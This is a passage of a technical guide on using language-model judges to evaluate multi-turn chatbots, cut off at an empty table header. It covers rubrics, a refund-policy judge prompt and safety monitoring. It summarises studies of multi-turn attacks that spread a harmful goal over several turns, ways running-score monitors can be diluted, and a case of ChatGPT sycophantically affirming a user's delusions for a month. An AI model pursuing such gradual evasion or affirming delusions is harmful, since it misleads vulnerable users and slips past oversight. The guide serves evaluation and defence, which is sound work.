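Suppose a team has 100 old conversations in which the bot promised a 60-day return, and in 60 of them the bot later refused the refund. In a test on the full transcripts, a judge without the policy could flag the promise in those 60 by noticing the contradiction, for a recall of up to 60%. Run live at the third reply, the same judge would have no later refusal to see, and so no sound basis for flagging any of the 100. Telling the judge in its prompt to ignore later turns is therefore no substitute for cutting off the transcript. The judges in the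 experiments above saw no later turns, so the results don't measure how much hindsight changes a judge's scores in practice.

### Criteria for appropriateness

"Is this reply appropriate?" is too vague to be a rubric. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tries to make it more specific with two ideas from linguistics.

A dialogue act is what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asking, thanking, offering or apologizing. One message can contain several. In an example from Ramnath and colleagues, a user who writes "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" gives positive feedback, thanks the assistant and asks a question. They found that people's dialogue acts changed from one message to the next about 73% of the time, so a reply that suited one message may not suit the next.

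The other idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that cooperative speakers follow maxims: be truthful, give enough information but not too much, be relevant, and be clear. Ramnath and colleagues used an extended list of twelve, which adds moral responsibility and openness about what the assistant doesn't know or can't do.

In Ramnath and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4o read a conversation with at least four user messages and two possible final replies. It analyzed the dialogue acts or the maxims, then picked the reply it judged better. It did this twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both picks matched the dataset's label. They also combined the methods by moving to the next one whenever the two picks disagreed. The table compares the accuracy of these methods with that of a plain judge and a reward model, which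 is a model trained to score the quality of replies.

| Method | Anthropic helpfulness test set | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 55.7% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Maxims | 49.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims | 62.6% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then a judge that explains its choice | 64.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
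| Largest reward model | 68.7% | 84.1% | 77.7% |

Dialogue acts helped on two of the three datasets, and maxims alone did worse than the plain judge on all three. The combinations look much better, but part of their gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts a split vote as a failure. On the Anthropic data, moving from dialogue acts alone to all three steps reduced split votes from 15.9% to 5.0%. Correct answers rose by 4.3 points and wrong answers by 6.6, a worse result than settling those split votes at random. On WildFeedback, the extra steps added about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

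The method is also less useful when a whole conversation is a narrow task such as debugging code. Ramnath and colleagues tested only choices between two replies, so their results don't show how well a judge would use these ideas to pass or fail a single reply.

Dialogue acts can still help a team write specific questions. If the customer's last message contains a question, the judge can check whether the reply answers it or says what information is missing. The team can draw other questions from the maxims, such as whether the reply leaves out a step the customer needs or hides that the bot doesn't know the answer. The refund bot's third reply would pass all of these checks. It fails only the maxim of truthfulness, which the judge can't apply without the facts.

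### Criteria for correctness

A judge without the shop's policy can't find the error in the third reply. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the missing fact is specific to that shop.

With the policy in its prompt, the judge can compare each claim in the reply with the passage that covers it. It then applies the rule to the customer, who bought the item 45 days ago.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested this kind of checking with planted errors. They took questions with supporting passages and changed one important fact throughout the passages, such as changing a 48% jump in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages, then judged the answers against the originals without knowing what had changed. This is much like a support bot reading an outdated policy page while its judge reads the current one.

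The judges caught 85% of the planted errors when an answer gave only the false version, and 67% when it gave both the true and the false version. They raised no flags in 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact instead of the planted one. The judges were checking answers to single questions, which is easier than checking a reply whose meaning depends on earlier turns.

A judge can also check a reply against the material the bot received. The judge in *Thinking While Speaking* uses the facts supplied to the speaking model as its only factual source. *SimXAI* compares replies with the output of the chatbot's software tools, and its judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on this question. But if the refund bot's search tool had returned an old page with a 60-day limit, the third reply would match its source and still be false. Running both checks would show whether the team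 needs to fix the bot or the page.

When a bot says it has done something, such as "I've booked your courier", the judge should also receive the record of the booking tool call. Pipecat's instructions tell the judge that a completed tool call is stronger evidence of an action than the bot's own statement.

### Yes or no, or one to five

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) provide some evidence for simple scales in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They collected conversations by professional writers, had models propose the next message at each point, and asked five people to rate each proposal, including whether it was a reasonable continuation. In pilot studies, raters had trouble placing one reasonable message above another, since a message either made sense or it didn't. Subasic and colleagues therefore made this question yes-or-no.

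They also compared a yes-or-no judge with one that used a scale from 1 to 5. When the judges rated how closely a message matched the content of what the writer had written, the yes-or-no judge had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.26 for the five-point judge. The yes-or-no judge also did better on one of two additional datasets (0.57 against 0.39) but worse on the other (0.32 against 0.41). The comparison is rough because they used a different correlation formula for each kind of score, but it gives no reason to expect better results from a five-point scale.

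A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether a fault is serious, like a wrong return deadline, or minor, like a misspelled street name. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a judge that scores each reply from 1 to 5 in two steps. The judge first decides whether the reply meets the user's minimum standard. If it does, the judge gives it a 4 or a 5, depending on how good it is. If it doesn't, the judge gives it a score from 1 to 3, depending on how serious the fault is. A simpler solution is to keep the yes-or-no verdict and add a question about severity.

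### When a question doesn't apply

Most replies in a support chat don't state a return deadline. If a judge has to answer yes or no to "Is the stated deadline correct?", neither answer fits them. Suppose the judge passes these replies by default, and only the third and sixth replies of the refund conversation state a deadline. The bot then passes on five of six replies, or 83%, even though it got only one of the two deadlines right.

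Pipecat's evaluation code lets the judge answer "not_applicable" when a criterion doesn't apply to a reply, instead of "meets" or "fails". After a simulated conversation ends, the code sends the judge one question per criterion for each of the bot's turns, plus one about whether the whole conversation achieved its goal. Six turns and three criteria make 18 questions plus that final one, all sent together. Each question about a turn includes only the conversation before that turn as context, so later turns can't affect the score.

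According to the documentation, "not applicable" is an option rather than a rule in the instructions because the judge could misapply a rule. If the instructions say that a criterion about some situation passes when the situation doesn't come up, the judge may apply that rule to a criterion such as "the reply states a price" and pass replies that never mention one.

For each question, the judge model gives a probability to every option. Only "fails" counts against the bot, so the confidence in a pass is the sum of the other two probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.55 for "meets", 0.30 for "not_applicable" and 0.15 for "fails", the turn passes with a confidence of 0.85. That number can hide doubt about whether the criterion applied, so a team should store all three probabilities. According to the documentation, these probabilities aren't calibrated when they come from an ordinary language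 model, so verdicts given with 85% confidence may not be right 85% of the time.

For scripted tests, the code also lets the judge answer "continue" when the bot has only greeted the user or said it is checking. The code then waits for more of the reply and runs the judge again. Without this option, a judge could fail "Let me look that up for you" for not containing the answer.

### The form of the answer

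A fixed format lets a program read the verdict. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of conversations, requires four fields in a set order: an analysis, the number of the worst reply, the type of problem and the verdict. Language models write their output in sequence, so the analysis must come before the verdict to influence it rather than just justify it.

There is less evidence that asking for an explanation makes verdicts more accurate. In Ramnath and colleagues' tests, a judge that explained its choice scored 55.9% on the Anthropic data, compared with 55.7% for one that didn't. Asking Subasic and colleagues' yes-or-no judge for an explanation lowered its correlation with human ratings of content from 0.40 to 0.23. The better reason to ask for an explanation is that a person may have to review the verdict.

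Pipecat uses one model to give the verdict and a second to give reasons for failures and low-confidence verdicts. The second model can't change a verdict. It reads the whole simulated conversation at once, so its explanation of why the third reply failed might mention a refusal in the sixth, which the first model couldn't have seen when it gave its verdict.

When a judge scores correctness, quotations are more useful than general explanations. Selvam and Ghosh had their judges report the wrong claim and identify the source passage. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the reply and the policy, and send the verdict to a person if they don't.

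### A complete prompt for the refund bot

The following prompt checks only whether the bot's claims about returns match the policy. The words in curly brackets are slots that the program fills in for each reply.

```
Check one reply from a shop's support bot against the shop's return policy.

POLICY (your only source of facts about returns)
{policy}

CONVERSATION BEFORE THE REPLY (context only)
{conversation}

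REPLY TO CHECK
{reply}

A "return claim" is any statement about which items customers can return,
by when, or whether this customer can return an item.

The judge should use the conversation to work out what the reply refers to and the customer's circumstances. It should not fail the reply for a mistake that appears only in an earlier reply, and it should ignore tone, length and style.

Choose one verdict:
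- "meets": the reply makes a return claim, and the policy supports it.
- "fails": the reply makes a return claim, and the policy contradicts it.
- "not_covered": the reply makes a return claim, and the policy neither
  supports nor contradicts it.
- "not_applicable": the reply makes no return claim.

If the reply makes several return claims, report the most serious result:
"fails" first, then "not_covered", then "meets".

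Respond only with a JSON object containing these fields in this order:
- "claim": the exact words from the reply, or null
- "policy_passage": the exact words from the policy, or null
- "analysis": one or two sentences comparing the two
- "affects_customer": "yes", "no" or "unknown", depending on whether a
  mistake changes what this customer can do
- "verdict": one of the four verdicts above
```

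For the third reply, the policy slot contains "Customers may return an item within 30 days of purchase." The conversation slot contains the first two turns and the customer's third message, including the fact that the purchase was 45 days ago. The reply slot contains "Yes, you can still return it. We accept returns for 60 days." The judge should answer:

```
{
  "claim": "We accept returns for 60 days.",
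  "policy_passage": "Customers may return an item within 30 days of purchase.",
  "analysis": "The reply gives a limit of 60 days, but the policy gives 30. The customer bought the item 45 days ago, so the policy does not allow a return.",
  "affects_customer": "yes",
  "verdict": "fails"
}
```

The "not_covered" option is for replies such as "You can return sale items too" when the policy doesn't mention sale items. Without it, the judge would have to approve a rule that the bot may have invented, or report a contradiction that isn't there.

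The fourth and fifth replies, about packing and the address, should get "not_applicable", and the sixth should get "meets", so a judge that misses the false promise in the third reply has no other chance to catch it before the refusal. A second judge could check whether following a reply would lead the customer to attempt a return that the policy doesn't allow. It should flag the third, fourth and fifth replies, which gives it more chances to catch the problem but makes it less suitable for counting separate mistakes.

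Before running the prompt on real chats, the team can change one fact at a time and see whether the judge's answer changes as it should. If the purchase was 20 days ago, the verdict should still be "fails", but "affects_customer" should become "no". If the policy allows 60 days, the verdict should become "meets". If the policy slot is empty, the verdict should become "not_covered", because the judge would have no policy on which to base a "fails".

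## Judging safety when harm builds up over several turns

The refund bot's false promise is in one reply, so a judge that checks each reply against the policy can find it. But in some unsafe conversations, every reply is acceptable on its own, and the harm comes from their combined effect.

### How acceptable replies add up to harm

An earlier message can change what a later one means. Asking when a neighbor is usually out is harmless if the user has a parcel to deliver, but not if they have spent the last ten messages planning revenge. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem with requests that look ordinary until the reader connects them to earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

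In other conversations, the user's state gets worse while the bot's replies stay much the same. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes over a million words of chat between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. According to Futurism, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Near-constant agreement over a month is cause for alarm, even though a single agreeable reply is not.

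Small concessions can also add up. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks for hints, then for more specific guidance, and ends up with a full solution. No single request stands out, but the bot has done the student's assignment.

Mishra and colleagues define this kind of failure by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every score computed from a single turn stays below the turn threshold, and a score that also uses the earlier turns crosses its own threshold at some point. The last condition limits the definition to harm that a scorer can detect from the conversation itself.

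In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave three chatbots 132 harmful goals, each presented once in a single message and once by a simulated user who worked toward it in steps, usually about four. When the goal was spread over several steps, the share of conversations with a harmful answer rose from 10% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1% to 42% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5-mini. The additional chances to give a harmful reply in a longer conversation explain only part of the rise. If each of four replies had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 34% of conversations would contain a harmful reply, compared with the 86% measured for Llama.

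### Three ways to score an essay chat

Suppose a school lets its homework bot explain things and give hints, but not write essays. A judge reads each reply on its own and scores how far it breaks that rule, from 0 to 1. An alert goes off if a single reply's score reaches 0.5 or the running total reaches 1.0.

| Reply | What the bot does | Turn score | Running total | Fading total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
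| 1 | Explains the essay question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Suggests three arguments | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Writes an outline | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Writes an opening sentence for each paragraph | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Expands the sentences into paragraphs | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Adds an introduction and smooths the transitions | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

No reply scores as high as 0.5. The fifth reply looks like editing because the student pastes in sentences without mentioning that the bot wrote them. The running total passes 1.0 at that reply, before the essay is complete.

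The trouble with a plain total is that it never goes down. A student who asks twenty harmless questions, each scoring 0.05, would also reach 1.0. The last column shrinks the old total by a fifth before adding each new score:

Rₜ = 0.8 × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ is the score of reply t and Rₜ is the total after it. Under this rule, the total for a chat in which every reply scores 0.05 never rises above 0.25, while the total for the essay chat passes 0.8 at the fifth reply. The drawback is that earlier risk counts for less with each new reply. If the student follows the fourth reply with ten questions whose replies score 0, the total falls from 0.62 to 0.07, and the bot can then continue the essay with little of the earlier risk still counted.

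A running total also can't help if the judge gives every piece a score of 0. It is safer to have the judge read the prefix and answer a question about the result so far, such as "Counting this reply, how much of the essay has the bot written?" The refund prompt included an instruction not to fail a reply for an earlier mistake. This judge needs the opposite instruction, because the earlier replies are part of what it measures. Its scores might be 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and the team should compare each one directly with the threshold, because adding them up would count the outline four times.

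A judge that reads the whole transcript afterwards can see that the outline in the third reply was the start of an essay the bot later wrote. The team can use these verdicts to count the conversations missed by the live judge and to adjust the live judge's threshold.

### Three signals measured across a conversation

Mishra and colleagues built a more elaborate running score from topic drift, accumulated information and falling refusals, all updated after every turn.

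Topic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from where it started. A small model turns the user's opening purpose and a summary of the current state each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 when they match and can rise to 2. The essay chat would score close to 0 because it stays on one topic. For schools, Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring drift from the kinds of help the rules allow.

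Accumulated information measures how much the bot has revealed about each person or organization. Every kind of fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. To score one person, divide the weight of the facts revealed so far by the weight of all the facts, then multiply by the square of the share of the number of facts revealed. Suppose the system tracks a name (0.05), an employer (0.10), a daily schedule (0.20) and a home address (0.35). As the bot reveals them in that order, the score goes from 0.004 to 0.05, 0.28 and 1. Most of the increase comes from the last fact, which completes the profile.

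The third signal rises when the bot refuses less and less often. The software looks for keywords that suggest refusal or hedging, then fits a straight line through the results for recent turns, six by default. The keyword method is poorly supported. When Mishra and colleagues compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on 200 excerpts, the two agreed only 11.5% of the time.

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted average. Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn, along with features such as reply length. They tested both methods on 240 synthetic conversations of eight turns each, half of them harmful, and compared the results with those of GPT-4o-mini given the full transcript. The table shows the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, for the original conversations and for a version with reworded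 templates.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Neural network trained to ignore the type of threat | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted average did little better than chance. With a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones in the original set. The first network's drop from 0.99 to 0.83 suggests it had partly learned the wording of the templates. Training it to ignore the type of threat removed the drop, but that version still flagged 17.5% of harmless conversations in the reworded set.

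GPT-4o-mini's perfect score suggests that the test was easy for any model that could read the text. Mishra and colleagues reject GPT-4o-mini for live use as too slow and expensive, but by their own figures it costs about $0.0003 and takes one to three seconds per conversation. Running it after each of the eight turns would cost less than a quarter of a cent. They tested it only on finished transcripts, so it's unclear how early it would have detected the harm.

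The test was also small, with only about 40 harmful conversations of each of three types, and the network could fail completely on a type it hadn't been trained on. When Mishra and colleagues trained the first network on two types and tested it on the third, it scored 1.00 for gradually wearing down refusals, 0.45 for splitting a forbidden request into pieces and 0.00 for collecting facts about a target, which means it ranked every harmful conversation of that last type below every harmless one. The harmless conversations of that type were about famous people such as Marie Curie, while the harmful ones used invented names, and the software picked out more names and places in the harmless ones.

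The test on conversations from outside the benchmark used 750 gradual attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, all three turns long. Without retraining, the first network scored 0.92, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic data, it caught only 21% of the attacks, with false alarms on 2% of the harmless chats. The ranking carried over much better than the threshold did. The ranking may look better than it should, though, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, and the network could have used differences in style to tell them apart.

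### Agreeing on the danger but not on when it began

Even experts can disagree about when a risk begins in a mental-health conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a live safety system against the judgments of five licensed psychologists. Most of the team works for the health company Sword Health.

The system first uses a small classifier to read each user message with all the earlier turns and label it safe, self-harm or harm to others. If the classifier finds a risk, a reasoning model checks whether the danger is real and current rather than exaggeration, metaphor or an account of past events. If the reasoning model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions on how to ask about it and which crisis resources to offer.

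For the test, a language model played 200 patients with profiles based on real mental-health posts. The simulated patients talked to GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B. When the system first confirmed a risk, the conversation split into two versions, one with the extra instructions and one without. This produced 662 different transcripts, which the psychologists labeled turn by turn without knowing about the comparison. A turn counted as risky if at least one psychologist labeled it risky.

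In 400 conversations with the system switched on, it detected 92% of the unsafe conversations (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, a specificity of 85%. Per turn, its sensitivity was only 57% and its specificity was 96%.

A small delay is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose the psychologists mark turns four to eight as risky and the system flags turns six to eight. Its recall per conversation is 100% because it flagged the dangerous conversation, but its recall per turn is only 60% because it flagged three of the five risky turns. The next table shows when the system first flagged the 264 conversations that the psychologists considered unsafe.

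| System's first flag, compared with the psychologists' | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 |
| Same turn | 146 |
| One turn later | 37 |
| Two or more turns later | 55 |
| Never | 21 |

In 60% of the 243 conversations it flagged, the system placed the start of the risk at the same turn as the psychologists. When more than one psychologist considered a conversation unsafe, they agreed with each other about as often, choosing the same turn in 61% of cases, turns one apart in 13% and turns further apart in 25%. Rein and colleagues' clinicians had similar trouble agreeing on labels for single turns.

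Disagreement among experts doesn't fully explain the system's errors. It was late in 92 conversations and early in only 5. Some of that imbalance comes from the labeling rule, which set the start of the risk at the first turn that any psychologist flagged, so a system that matched the typical psychologist would often look late. But 76 of the 264 conversations (29%) got their first flag at least two turns late or not at all, which could matter a great deal to someone in a crisis.

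A team that scores by turn therefore shouldn't treat a single turn as the only correct place for a flag. It can report the share of dangerous conversations the judge catches and, separately, how late the first flag comes. In this test, the system flagged 183 of the 264 conversations (69%) either at the psychologists' turn or at the next one. Areias and colleagues recommend treating turn scores as inputs to a continuing assessment, not as final conclusions. Once a judge has detected a serious risk, a calm message two turns later shouldn't reset the assessment to "safe".

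The results also depend on how many psychologists must agree on a label. When Areias and colleagues required a majority instead of just one, precision for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, while the results for self-harm hardly changed. Many of the system's warnings about harm to others had the support of only a minority of the psychologists.

The added instructions raised the estimated chance of a proper response to the risk, as judged by the psychologists, from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The gain for GPT-5-chat could be anywhere from 7 to 50 points. The ratings cover only conversations in which a psychologist saw a risk, so they leave out the 15% of safe conversations that the system flags. In those, a user who is merely sad might suddenly be asked about suicide.

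### Choosing among several responses

The mental-health system follows a set protocol when it confirms a risk. TrajSafe, the monitor that Guo and colleagues built, can choose among several responses. Before the chatbot answers, TrajSafe reads the conversation so far and the user's latest message. By default it does nothing, but it can give the chatbot an instruction, hidden from the user, to engage with extra care, ask what the user is trying to do, limit what the answer contains, steer toward a safer goal, or refuse. In the essay chat, a monitor like this could have the chatbot ask to see the student's own attempt.

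During training, TrajSafe earned credit for safe outcomes and for restraint. In harmful conversations, it got full credit for restraint if it intervened once or twice, and lost 0.3 for each additional intervention. In harmless conversations, a single intervention cut the restraint credit from 1 to less than 0.3.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios with simulated users. They compared it with several existing safety classifiers, and the table includes the one that reduced harm the most, a version of GPT-oss-safeguard that checks the user's messages. "Harm" is the share of harmful scenarios in which the chatbot gave a harmful answer. "Needless refusals" is the share of harmless scenarios in which it refused a legitimate request.

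| Chatbot | Protection | Harm | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86% | 9% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 30% | 55% |
| | TrajSafe | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42% | 21% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 14% | 62% |
| | TrajSafe | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14% | 12% |
| | GPT-oss-safeguard | 6% | 53% |
| | TrajSafe | 1% | 15% |

TrajSafe caused needless refusals in only one to four more conversations per chatbot, out of 146. GPT-oss-safeguard read the same history, so access to earlier turns can't explain the difference between them. But when GPT-oss-safeguard flagged a message, the chatbot received a standard warning, whereas TrajSafe could choose a milder instruction. Having a choice wasn't enough by itself, since a monitor that had instructions but no special training stepped in on 96% of turns in harmless conversations with GPT-5-mini, compared with 5% for TrajSafe.

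The refusal rate may make TrajSafe look slightly less intrusive than it is, because it doesn't count unnecessary questions or changes of direction. TrajSafe also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of scenarios used in the test. On harmful tasks from a separate benchmark, harm was 15% for Llama and 8% for Qwen with TrajSafe, compared with 33% and 15% with GPT-oss-safeguard. Guo and colleagues don't report a rate of needless refusals for those tasks.

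### Safeguards in very long chats

A chatbot's own safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages.

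The chat with Brooks was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, and the studies above used shorter conversations. Mishra and colleagues used eight turns per synthetic conversation, and the transcripts from Areias and colleagues averaged about 14. The latter study found no significant decline in detection as conversations got longer, but only 47 of its 400 transcripts had 19 turns or more.

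It's also hard to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots' failures became more likely as simulated users grew more emotional. But the simulator made users more emotional on a fixed schedule, from mild confusion in the first fifth of the conversation to final defiance in the last, so emotion and turn number rose together. A team could separate the two effects by placing the same worrying message after 5, 50 and 500 ordinary turns and comparing the replies.

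OpenAI has announced several changes since August 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described a model update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations.

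By May 2026, OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. In its tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The same announcement introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat into later ones. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They address a gap in every method above, since a running score that resets with each new chat would miss a risk that a user reveals over several days. But an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later chats. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance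 to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

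## Checking the judge against human ratings

With the refund prompt, the judge gives a clear verdict on every reply, even those it misreads. To find out how far to trust these verdicts, a team can have people rate a sample of the same replies and compare their ratings with the judge's. Each question needs its own check, since a judge that is reliable on return deadlines may be poor on tone.

### Collecting the human ratings

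The sample needs enough bad replies to show whether the judge catches them. If the judge flags 2% of 10,000 replies, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four flagged ones. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, used the judge's labels to choose its sample so that both verdicts appeared for every criterion. The refund team could likewise draw 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies.

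This sample no longer resembles real traffic, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose people confirm 80 of the 100 flags and find 2 bad replies among the 100 that the judge passed. Within the sample, the judge caught 80 of 82 bad replies. But the 100 unflagged replies stand for 9,800, so the 2 misses stand for 196, and the 80 confirmed flags stand for only 160. The judge's estimated recall on real traffic is 160 out of 356, or 45%. Because that estimate depends heavily on two misses, it would be worth rating many more unflagged replies.

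At least two people should rate each item independently. They should see what the judge sees (the policy and the prefix for a turn score, the whole transcript for a conversation score), but not the judge's verdict or reasons. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that talk with several people, annotators could read the judge's written evidence while they labeled. The judge agreed with them on 82.6% of judgments, slightly more than they agreed with each other (79.3%), but reading its evidence may have biased their labels toward its verdicts.

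Raters also need practice. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a paper on chatbots that respond to health misinformation, three doctoral students first rated ten practice replies. They then rated alone, and afterward discussed their largest disagreements with an expert. Such a discussion often exposes an unclear rubric, but the team should calculate agreement from the ratings people gave before the discussion.

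The human raters and the judge should apply the same criteria, though the wording of their instructions can differ. Subasic and colleagues found that their judges did worse with the human raters' instructions than with prompts written for the judges.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that an annotator needed about 24 to 36 minutes per case. At that rate, having three annotators rate each of the paper's 242 conversations would take roughly 290 to 440 hours in total. Checking one reply against a return policy is much quicker, but human samples still tend to be small. The team should use some of the labels to improve the judge's prompt and save the rest for a final test. Otherwise, the test will measure how well the prompt fits the examples used to improve it.

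### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If a person and a judge each flag 10 of 100 replies, with 5 in common, they agree on 90 replies, and raw agreement is 90%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 5 + 85 = 90 of the 100 replies, or 90%, but a judge that passed every reply would agree with the raters just as often.

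Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the person and the judge each flagged 10% of replies at random, both would flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The judge has covered 44% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

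The value of 0.44 is also uncertain because only 15 of the 100 replies got a flag from anyone. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.77. The interval should be wider if many of the replies come from the same conversations, because such replies aren't independent tests of the judge.

Kappa counts missed faults and false alarms equally, so the team should also check which kind of error the judge makes more often. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge of meeting summaries with two annotators. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted something they both rejected in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the criterion. A judge with that pattern of errors would be poor at catching faults, even if its kappa were respectable.

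For scores on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements, such as a 4 against a 5, less than large ones, such as a 1 against a 5. Gwet's AC1, which Acikgoz and colleagues used, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. AC1 is 0.88 for the judge in the table and 0.89 for the judge that passes everything. AC1 values therefore aren't comparable with kappas, and they are weak evidence of whether a judge catches rare failures.

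### How well people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and human raters can be excellent or disappointing, depending on how well the raters agree with each other on the same question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether chatbot replies broke a rubric. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71 and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves.

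Comparing the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other is fair only if both figures use the same kind of human label. *The Collaboration Tax* reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and the majority vote of four experts on one criterion, but only 0.40 among the experts. These figures aren't directly comparable because a majority vote is less noisy than a single opinion. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, while their majority is right 94% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time would match that majority in 77% of cases, so it would seem better than the people even though it is equally accurate. Measuring the judge's agreement with each person and averaging the results avoids this problem.

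One annotator isn't enough either, because a judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which annotator is chosen. *MemUse* (2026) examined whether a chatbot made natural use of what it remembered about a user. On 56 items, the same judge had a kappa of 0.43 with one annotator and 0.21 with the other. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other (interval 0.34 to 0.78).

A judge can match the level of agreement between human experts and still miss many of the labels those experts agree on. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. One expert labeled 320 replies, and a second labeled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On a four-way question about what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the judge's kappa was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between the experts.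 But when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 45% of the time. That figure rose to 85% after the researchers merged the four categories into two, whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, so the judge could be trusted only with the simpler question.

Judges also tend to match human labels less often on items that people disagree about. In Subasic and colleagues' study, five people rated each message, and their average kappa with each other was just 0.33. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those, a yes-or-no judge matched the human label 93% of the time, compared with 80% when only three or four people agreed. A judge using a five-point scale matched the human label 63% of the time when all five agreed, 38% when three or four did, and 34% when the most common score had only two votes.

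Disputed items should be reported separately from unanimous ones, not discarded. They have no clear right answer, but a live judge has to score them too, so a test that leaves them out will make the judge look better than it is. A judge that fails on the unanimous items needs to be improved. If people disagree widely, that suggests the question itself should be revised.

### Judges of whole conversations

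In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) had twelve people rate 37 conversations between a simulated driver and a car's assistant. Each person gave a 0, 1 or 2 for following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. Six language models then scored the same conversations with the same rubric. The kappas below are weighted and averaged over every pairing of a judge with a person, so they are comparable with the figure for people.

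| Judge | Kappa | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
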